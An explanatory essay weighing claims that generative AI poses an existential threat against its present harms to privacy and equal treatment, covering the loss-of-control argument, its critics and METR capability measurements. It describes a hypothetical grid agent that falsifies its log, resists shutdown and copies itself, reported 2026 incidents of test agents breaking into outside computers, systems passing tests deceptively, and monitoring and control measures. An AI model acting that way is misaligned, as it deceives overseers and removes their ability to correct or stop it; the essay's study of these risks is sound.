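# Generative AI as an existential threat, and its present harms to privacy and equal treatment

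## What is being claimed, and who claims it?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code after training on very large collections of existing material. It became familiar to the public through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and people have disagreed about its dangers almost from the start. Some researchers, and some leaders of the companies that build these systems, say later versions could kill everyone or permanently cripple humanity. Others say this is speculation that distracts from harms people already suffer, above all to their privacy and equal treatment.

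### From predicting text to acting

Most of the dispute concerns language models, which are first trained to predict text. Developers cut a huge body of text into short pieces, mostly words and parts of words, and have the model assign a probability to every piece that could come next in a given passage. They then adjust the model's internal numbers (many billions in a large model) so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability, and repeat this across trillions of pieces. To generate text, a program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

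A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions carried out well, and they reinforce answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum or working code. The result is an assistant like ChatGPT.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A program scans the model's output for commands ("open this page", "run this code"), executes them, and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. An agent assigned to fix faulty software may run it, read the error message, change a file and run it again, hundreds of times without anyone watching. The same model can also answer questions in a chat window, but its mistakes can do more immediate damage in an agent, because a wrong command can delete a file before anyone has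 a chance to catch the error. The existential claim is mostly about agents and their successors, whereas many complaints about privacy and discrimination also apply to ordinary chatbots.

### What "existential" means

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. A disaster is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways of coping, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

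Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, listed three others: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good order and then ruins its prospects. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a shorter definition from the philosopher Toby Ord's book: an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorted such catastrophes by the future that humanity could no longer escape: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilised world stuck in a terrible form.

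A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover, though not everyone uses the term so strictly. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition.

Bostrom does not count a disaster as existential if humanity could recover from it, even if it kills billions. He took his reason from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the second removes all the generations that might have followed. That is a judgement about the value of future lives, and a reader can reject it and still fear extinction because it would kill everyone now alive.

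A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would cause more than 800 million deaths, far more than both world wars combined, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom put the Black Death and the world wars in this recoverable class, while insisting that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as existential under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, even if the population grew under it. Bostrom did not count a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, so the distinction depends on whether the regime is permanent, however cruel it is.

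Showing that a language model could help a terrorist cause a pandemic does not by itself establish an existential risk, because the step from mass death to extinction or permanent collapse needs a separate argument. Proof that no weapon could reach every human would answer the extinction claim but not the claim about dictatorship. The possibility of dictatorship also prevents a neat division between future and present dangers, since Bostrom named advanced surveillance as one of the things that could protect a world government from revolt.

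Two more terms describe how AI might cause such outcomes. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

### Personal data and discrimination

Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person. It includes names, medical records, and combinations of details that single somebody out, such as a postcode and a date of birth. Data protection authorities, such as the Garante in Italy and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in the United Kingdom, enforce the law on personal data.

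Discrimination, intended or not, means that people are treated worse or get worse outcomes because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. If a recruiter's software ranks the same CV lower under a woman's name, that is discrimination even if its makers never thought about sex.

### The dispute since 2023

Alan Turing wrote in 1951, long before generative AI existed, that one should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. This worry became a matter of mass politics in the spring of 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. The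 institute counts 31,810 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

The companies did not pause. People tend to forget how mixed the letter's contents were. Its concerns include propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, and its demands include watermarks for synthetic content, audits and liability for harm that AI causes. Its first reference is to a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Gebru nevertheless became one of the letter's best-known critics. She and others called it sensationalist and thought it promoted a science-fiction scenario over the problems of existing systems. At the end of the same month, the Garante acted against ChatGPT over personal data, without relying on any risk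 of extinction.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a much narrower text in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current systems, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook, signed.

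The Statement contains no demands, so an executive could sign it and keep building AI. Three did, which is a large part of why critics distrusted it. It also mentions only extinction, whereas the pause letter had covered nearly every concern about AI. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, tried to head off the objection that the Statement neglected present harms. In the press release, he listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks and asked governments to confront the existential risk "also". Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, were not persuaded. They make the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention and resources away from present harms.

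The campaign continued in September 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The call has more than 134,000 signatures. But the dispute returned to the front pages only in the second half of 2026. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces the post that spread furthest, which had 24 million views within two days. In it he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the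 decade.

Other insiders backed him. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe this. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

News reports from those weeks often use the phrase "going rogue". Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains it as an agent acting beyond its assigned task. This is a much lower bar than loss of control, because operators may still be able to shut down an agent that has gone rogue in this sense.

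### Four positions in late 2026

**The threat is real and urgent.** Amodei is the most prominent person building the technology who holds this view. He warned on 12 September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spend more time on safeguards, Veiga reports. He wants the whole industry to slow down. Altman has told his staff that OpenAI could coordinate the pace of its work with other companies, according to a late September opinion piece in the Financial Express.

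Hinton goes further. In November he told Channel 4 News, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there is "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, though he thinks people could still do a lot to prevent it. He credits Anthropic with speaking openly about the danger but does not accept its argument for pressing on in case China gets there first.

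Hassabis's position is harder to classify. In a July note, summarised by the Financial Express, he said he expected artificial general intelligence (a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain) within a few years and called for a global watchdog under American leadership. This is consistent with what he signed in 2023, but he was urging oversight more than predicting disaster.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He believes a good outcome is possible, but probably only if the whole industry changes course.

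**The threat is real but distant or small.** Mark Zuckerberg, Wang's chief executive, comes closest to this view. In an August manifesto, he argued that people overstate the concerns about AI and that the bigger danger is one company or government controlling it. Such control could also be an existential catastrophe if it became a permanent dictatorship. Musk is somewhere between this position and the previous one. In July he predicted that humans would lose control in about ten years, and he continues to build AI.

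**Some say the threat is false or exaggerated.** Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, calls predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and sees "zero chance" that AI will end the world by 2030, and President Donald Trump calls the fear of rogue AI a hoax, according to the Financial Express piece. In November Trump still opposed any slowdown because it would give China the advantage, according to *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* in the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa. Beijing sees the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accuses Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments will restrict open-source models, which anyone can download, and Anthropic will profit, according to *AI के भविष्य पर छिड़ी बहस* in the Hindi daily Jagran.

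These three objections are quite different. Huang disputes the facts, though his flat denial for 2030 leaves 2040 open. Trump's point about China concerns the consequences of slowing down, and its validity does not depend on whether the threat is real. LeCun's charge concerns motive, but all sides have interests here. Nvidia sells the chips on which AI runs, and Meta has favoured open models. Such interests are a reason to check what each of these men says, but they do not settle whether he is right.

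**The present harms are the real danger.** Gebru and Bender are the best-known proponents of this position. Their most influential statements date from 2021 and 2023, before the current kind of AI agents existed. The position overlaps with the previous one but is distinct, because someone can think regulators should prioritize a biased hiring system over a hypothetical takeover without having a firm view on whether a takeover is possible.

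That last position raises two questions that people often conflate: whether the existential claim is true, and whether making it harms the response to present harms. Evidence on the first comes from how AI systems behave and from arguments about how their successors would behave. Evidence on the second comes from newspapers, legislators' agendas, regulators' budgets and court cases. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, a true warning can draw attention away from a privacy scandal, and a false one can bring in money and inspectors that privacy regulators then put to good use. Yet people on one side keep inferring that the threat must be hype because talk of it is distracting, and people on the other that the talk does no harm because the threat is real.

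## How could generative AI escape human control, and does the argument hold?

The case for the existential claim rests mainly on an argument about loss of control, the core of which dates from 1965. The mathematician I. J. Good observed that year that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that far surpassed people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), he added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who make the argument today give reasons to doubt that such a machine would be docile.

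The most forceful statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They claim that building a superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Reviewers have been hard on the book. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds that it doesn't fully explain its premises. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, takes the reasoning more seriously, but thinks it leaves open how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what would happen before such an AI appeared.

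### The argument in five premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning in five steps. If we rearrange it so that each disputed claim stands alone, it looks like this:

1. AI systems will come to surpass people at planning, persuasion and most other mental work.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals that their developers intend.
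3. Almost any goal makes it useful to keep running, to gather resources and to prevent changes to the goal (instrumental convergence).
4. High intelligence does not by itself bring good goals (the orthogonality thesis).
5. People will give such systems wide access to computers, money and machinery.

Conclusion: people could permanently lose the ability to correct or stop these systems.

Suppose a company builds an agent, some generations after today's, to run a national electricity grid. The agent forecasts demand, buys power, sends out repair crews and negotiates with suppliers, all better than the engineers it replaced (premise 1). Its developers reinforced whatever kept the official log of blackouts short. A short log usually means that homes have power, but training may have produced an agent that pursues the short log itself (premise 2). The agent can't keep the log short if someone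 switches it off, so staying on serves its goal, as do spare computers, money and control over the log (premise 3). It could explain that the engineers really wanted the lights on in hospitals, but knowing this wouldn't change what it pursues (premise 4). It already operates the switches, pays contractors and sends email, and similar agents run the banks and the telephone network (premise 5).

The engineers eventually discover that the log is false and try to retrain the agent. By then the agent has copies elsewhere, and shutting it down would black out the country. If they never regain control, and the same thing happens across the economy, humanity can no longer decide its own future, even if nobody has died.

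"Goal" here describes behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They are willing to say that it "wants" to win, without supposing that it feels anything.

This route to disaster requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of all five at about 59%. At 50% each, the figure is about 3%. So two people who disagree moderately about each premise can reach very different estimates for all five. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Reaching that figure by this route requires about 99.9% confidence in each premise.

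### Will machines out-plan and out-persuade people?

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons to expect superintelligence at some point. Companies are trying to build it and would profit from it, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics prevents machines from thinking better than brains. Chips also switch far faster than neurons fire, and software can copy itself in minutes.

The most developed objection is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people, because humans owe their power over their surroundings to tools, and AI is one of those tools. Machines win easily at chess because fast calculation is a great advantage there, but they think few real tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not meaningfully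 outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The phrase about self-interest limits which threats this prediction rules out. The essay discounts experiments in which an AI talks people into giving a small bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. But an escaping system might only need a technician to give a password to what seems to be a colleague, and the technician wouldn't think he was acting against his interests either.

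Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* (a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years), replied that no evolutionary pressure pushed human forecasting to its limit. The two computer scientists answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had never relied on a biological limit, since tools and training keep improving what people can do. I think a different difficulty is more serious.

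Such helpers are useful only if people can trust them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity wouldn't know how to steer any of these systems well enough, so the agents could collude and leave people out. Kraus answers that steering them may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The objection to the first premise therefore depends on the second.

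In 2024 the law professor Peter Salib made an argument against the intelligence explosion. He argued that an AI building a more powerful successor faces the same problem as people do, because it can't guarantee that the successor will share its goals. A rational AI might therefore decline to build one. This argument applies to a system that upgrades itself on its own initiative, but not to companies that order their systems to do AI research, which is the route companies are pursuing.

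### What goals does training produce?

A common objection to the second premise is that text prediction isn't agency. If a model trained only to predict text produces a threat, it does so because threats occur in human writing. This is a fair description of such a model, but developers then reinforce success at tasks, which makes any behavior that reliably helps the model succeed more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training a mind to succeed amounts to training it to want, in the sense that the chess engine Stockfish wants to win.

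The goal can go wrong in two ways. Developers may ask for the wrong thing, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Or they may reward the right thing and still get a system that pursues something else. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the human taste for ice cream. Evolution favoured bodies that survive and reproduce, but humans crave food that does little for either. Nobody could have seen the mismatch before there were supermarkets. Similarly, a short log is a sign of a working grid only until the agent gains control of the log.

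Engineers can't settle the matter by inspecting the model. They can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can tell from 500 billion numbers how a model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

Kraus thinks the comparison with evolution proves less than those who make it suppose. AI companies can pause development to check how it is going, add clever test cases and make changes, which no one could do with evolution. They also have to sell useful products and obey the law. Sceptics add that a system that took its instructions far too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it a major one.

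That last point answers the crude Midas case, but it helps less with the grid agent, which does well on every test that relies on the log. Testing removes only the faults that testers can see, and a system that can recognise a test could behave well just to pass it.

### Survival and resources as means

The third premise comes from Bostrom and from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who described such drives in 2008. It distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve its final goals. Agents with different final goals tend to share the same instrumental goals.

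Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, shows how this works for the least obvious of them, the protection of the goal itself. Imagine a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can judge the switch only by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would usually mean fewer, so it keeps its goal. But if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopted the new goal, and offered a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did, the machine would switch because that would result in more paperclips.

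Yann LeCun has long argued that a will to dominate comes from evolution, and that machines won't have one unless someone builds it in. He may well be right, but the premise doesn't rely on an instinct such as fear of death. The grid agent only has to plan well enough to predict that a shutdown would end its work on the log.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a more damaging objection. He examined Bostrom's claims in 2024 and found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence, but thought the claim that catastrophe is the default was vastly overstated, according to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), which Salib co-wrote. One reason for caution is that a useful step can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. An agent that books a train ticket gains almost nothing by resisting shutdown afterwards, and a fight with its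 owner could spoil the booking. The grid agent's task never ends, so it has much more to gain from resisting shutdown. The premise is convincing for systems with open-ended goals and few competing ones, a much narrower category than "almost any goal". But companies are moving their agents in this direction, because a system that works towards a goal for longer without supervision is worth more to them.

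### Would a superintelligence know better?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. But under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so superintelligence wouldn't guarantee concern for human values.

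Müller and Cannon offer the most careful version of Mitchell's thought. They say the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its proponents say that a superintelligence would escape control, they mean general intelligence, the full range of human abilities and more. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end. But a being with general intelligence can reflect on its ends. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to reject that goal, and presumably so could a superintelligence. And if the machine has only instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how it becomes dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, plays far better than any human but has no grasp of anything beyond the board.

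Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but denies that it would usually change them, since it would judge them by the goals it already has. For a system that values only victories at Go, he says, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility is false if the number of victories stays the same. Greater intelligence would help it reject that claim, just as it helps people reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could motivate any mind that grasped them.

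His reply works well for a machine with a single fixed goal, but he assumes such a machine from the start. People often reflect on their goals because those goals conflict, and a system that has learned from human writing may have conflicting goals too. The other half of the dilemma is weaker now than it was in 2021. It was reasonable then to ask how a chess program could ever act outside chess, but an agent that can browse the web and run code isn't limited to a single game.

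The thesis is also weaker than some people who use it think. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom's arguments show only that a highly intelligent AI could have terrible goals, but people then treat this as likely. The fourth premise merely removes the reassurance that high intelligence would guarantee good goals, so any reason to expect bad ones has to come from the second premise.

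### What changes with language models

The classic argument imagined a maximiser. In one of Bostrom's versions, an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips does so, but it can never be quite certain of its count, so it ends up turning the solar system into counting equipment. Writers at the time often treated an AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which leave room for people.

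Language models don't fit this description. They learn from human writing, so their goals, as far as they have any, are roughly human. They have also become good at reasoning without turning into maximisers. The AI Frontiers article remarks that it is hard to imagine one of them recounting paperclips for ever. This weakens the second premise, since a model trained on the story of Midas can explain what he meant by his wish. The fourth premise is still true of what is possible, but a random draw is no longer a sensible guide to what is likely.

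The more a system's abilities come from reinforcement learning, the less its training on human writing guarantees about its goals. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1 went through a second phase of training, in which developers rewarded long chains of reasoning that led to answers a program could verify. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, whose strategies people sometimes find incomprehensible. How far a system's goals drift as a result is an empirical question that can't be settled from first principles.

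Even an AI with human-like goals could be dangerous, since people have such goals and still rob one another and go to war over scarce resources. Language models also make the fifth premise much easier to believe. Someone would have had to give the paperclip machine a factory, whereas businesses connect language models to their email, code and accounts because this access makes them useful.

### Access, adoption and dependence

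Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will take decades to hand over anything that matters to AI. They point out that electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories first had to change their layout and ways of working. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic, which missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had looked accurate in testing because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

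They also list ways to control a system whose goals nobody trusts. Operators can give it only the permissions it needs, make its actions reversible, install circuit breakers that halt it automatically and have simpler AI systems monitor it. In their later guide, they say such control doesn't seem particularly hard. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes both this view and the claim about slow adoption.

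The sepsis example is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because hospitals were using the tool before anyone caught the fault. They admit other exceptions. A company could be so large that its failure would bring down much of society, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

A deeper disagreement concerns where the danger arises. *Lab vs. Life*, a comparison of the two views, notes that in *AI 2027* superintelligence develops in relative isolation in a laboratory, whereas for Narayanan and Kapoor progress comes from long feedback between research and real use. If superintelligence can develop in a laboratory, slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during tests, which counts against the view that risks arise only once companies deploy a system. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) adds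 that a gradual start doesn't show that the impact will stay gradual.

Another objection is that AI depends on people to keep it running. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues identify three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competition for resources, hunting, and changes to the environment. None fits AI at present, because people supply its electricity and chips, it can't hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build. To do without humans, an AI would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Until it has these, they say, a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would need people much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen.

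This is a good argument against early extinction but a much weaker one against loss of control. People depend on wheat, yet they decide where it grows. An AI that needed human labour would have a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to let them make the decisions. It could also get them to build what it needed by paying or deceiving them. Richards and colleagues anticipate that it might use deception, and recommend tackling the manipulation and fraud that already exist. That would help, but in recommending it they concede that AI's dependence on people is not enough protection by itself.

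### Could people stop in time?

The same essay contains a version of what Swoboda and colleagues call the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and failed to switch it off. People could intervene at each of these points, so they can prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker tells anyone worried about a doomsday computer, "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

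Even if every premise is true, it follows only that people can prevent the catastrophe, not that they will. On that question, Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it.

They have little faith in the later ones. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, break into military networks through unknown software flaws and store copies of itself in many places. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do serious harm. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence, and this reply invites the same complaint. A superintelligence that is by definition better than people at everything would of course get past the off switch, but that doesn't follow for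 a system that is brilliant at code and mediocre at deception, or only moderately ahead of its makers. Against such a system, it would help a great deal if companies guarded their models better and had cheap AI monitors read everything an agent writes, as Kraus suggests.

The checkpoint before superintelligence looks more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would do either, because new abilities have appeared in models without warning, tools for inspecting a model's workings can produce plausible but false explanations, and competition rewards companies for playing down the risk. They also cite the companies' refusal to pause in 2023. Amodei and Altman are now open to a coordinated pace. Their statements are not binding, but they make the refusal a less reliable guide to what the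 companies would do when the danger looks closer.

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story in which people miss every chance to stop. An AI called Sable evades its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus objects that the people in the story are implausibly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. Events in 2026 partly support him, because the companies traced real break-ins to their own agents, and alarm followed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that public alarm may rise, but that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks.

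Much then depends on whether AI improves gradually or suddenly. If it improves gradually, developers can use each generation to study and check the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely differs from one that could kill everyone, so relying on such tests is like sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. They also think that any AI able to solve the problem for us would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp divide, and finds it hard to rule out systems capable enough to help with the research but still safe to use.

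If AI improves gradually, an agent that runs one town's electricity might falsify its log while engineers can still read the meters and switch it off. They could then find out what in its training caused the fault. After a sudden jump in ability, the first agent able to hide a false log might already be running the whole country's grid.

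## What have recent systems shown about capability and loss of control?

The speed of AI progress can be partly measured, and the measurements from 2025 and 2026 mainly concern the first premise, that machines will surpass people at most mental work. The evidence on goals and access comes mostly from a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other people's computers during tests.

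### How long a task can AI complete?

The most widely cited measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs a model as an agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. If a task takes people time *t*, the curve has the form

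P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance is one half. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks:

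| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |

Over the whole period since 2019 the horizon doubled about every 196 days. From 2024 on, it doubled about every 89 days.

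In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the model's figure is best read as "at least 16 hours". Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. A model that solves nearly every task also provides little information for fitting the upper end of the curve, so small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but barely changed those of older models.

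Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth somewhat less impressive, but the more recent growth was in the harder range.

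A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble most jobs. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and vague standards. METR itself compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and it found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole.

In November, METR addressed part of this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers the kinds of work that matter for AI research. The new set of tasks includes some that are much longer and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed AI evaluations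 useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which would explain the difference. So the first premise looks strong for checkable work but much less certain for work that depends on judgement.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines. The most direct evidence on this is an 11-week investigation that METR carried out at Anthropic and published on 5 November. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this, and it attributes most of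 the acceleration to AI. So far the models mainly assist human researchers, who still control the process, though METR sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

Staff who use Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate that it makes them about 12 times as productive. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and they are hard to reconcile with progress that has only doubled. Staff may overestimate how much the model helps them, or something other than their time may limit the pace, such as the wait for experiments to finish. The newest models may also be too recent to have had their full effect.

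METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks, which would count against the second explanation. But the blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) He nevertheless thinks that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, had already given estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace jumped once with Mythos and otherwise didn't change. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

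The best counter-evidence is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff work with AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. Naam says he uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released any in comparable detail.

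Naam and METR could both be right. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast on benchmarks while AI still handles only short stretches of messy research. Performance on real research matters more for Good's argument, since an intelligence explosion requires machines that can do the research themselves. But even if progress still depends on human researchers, doubling its pace halves the time available to study each generation of models before the next arrives.

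### The break-in at Hugging Face

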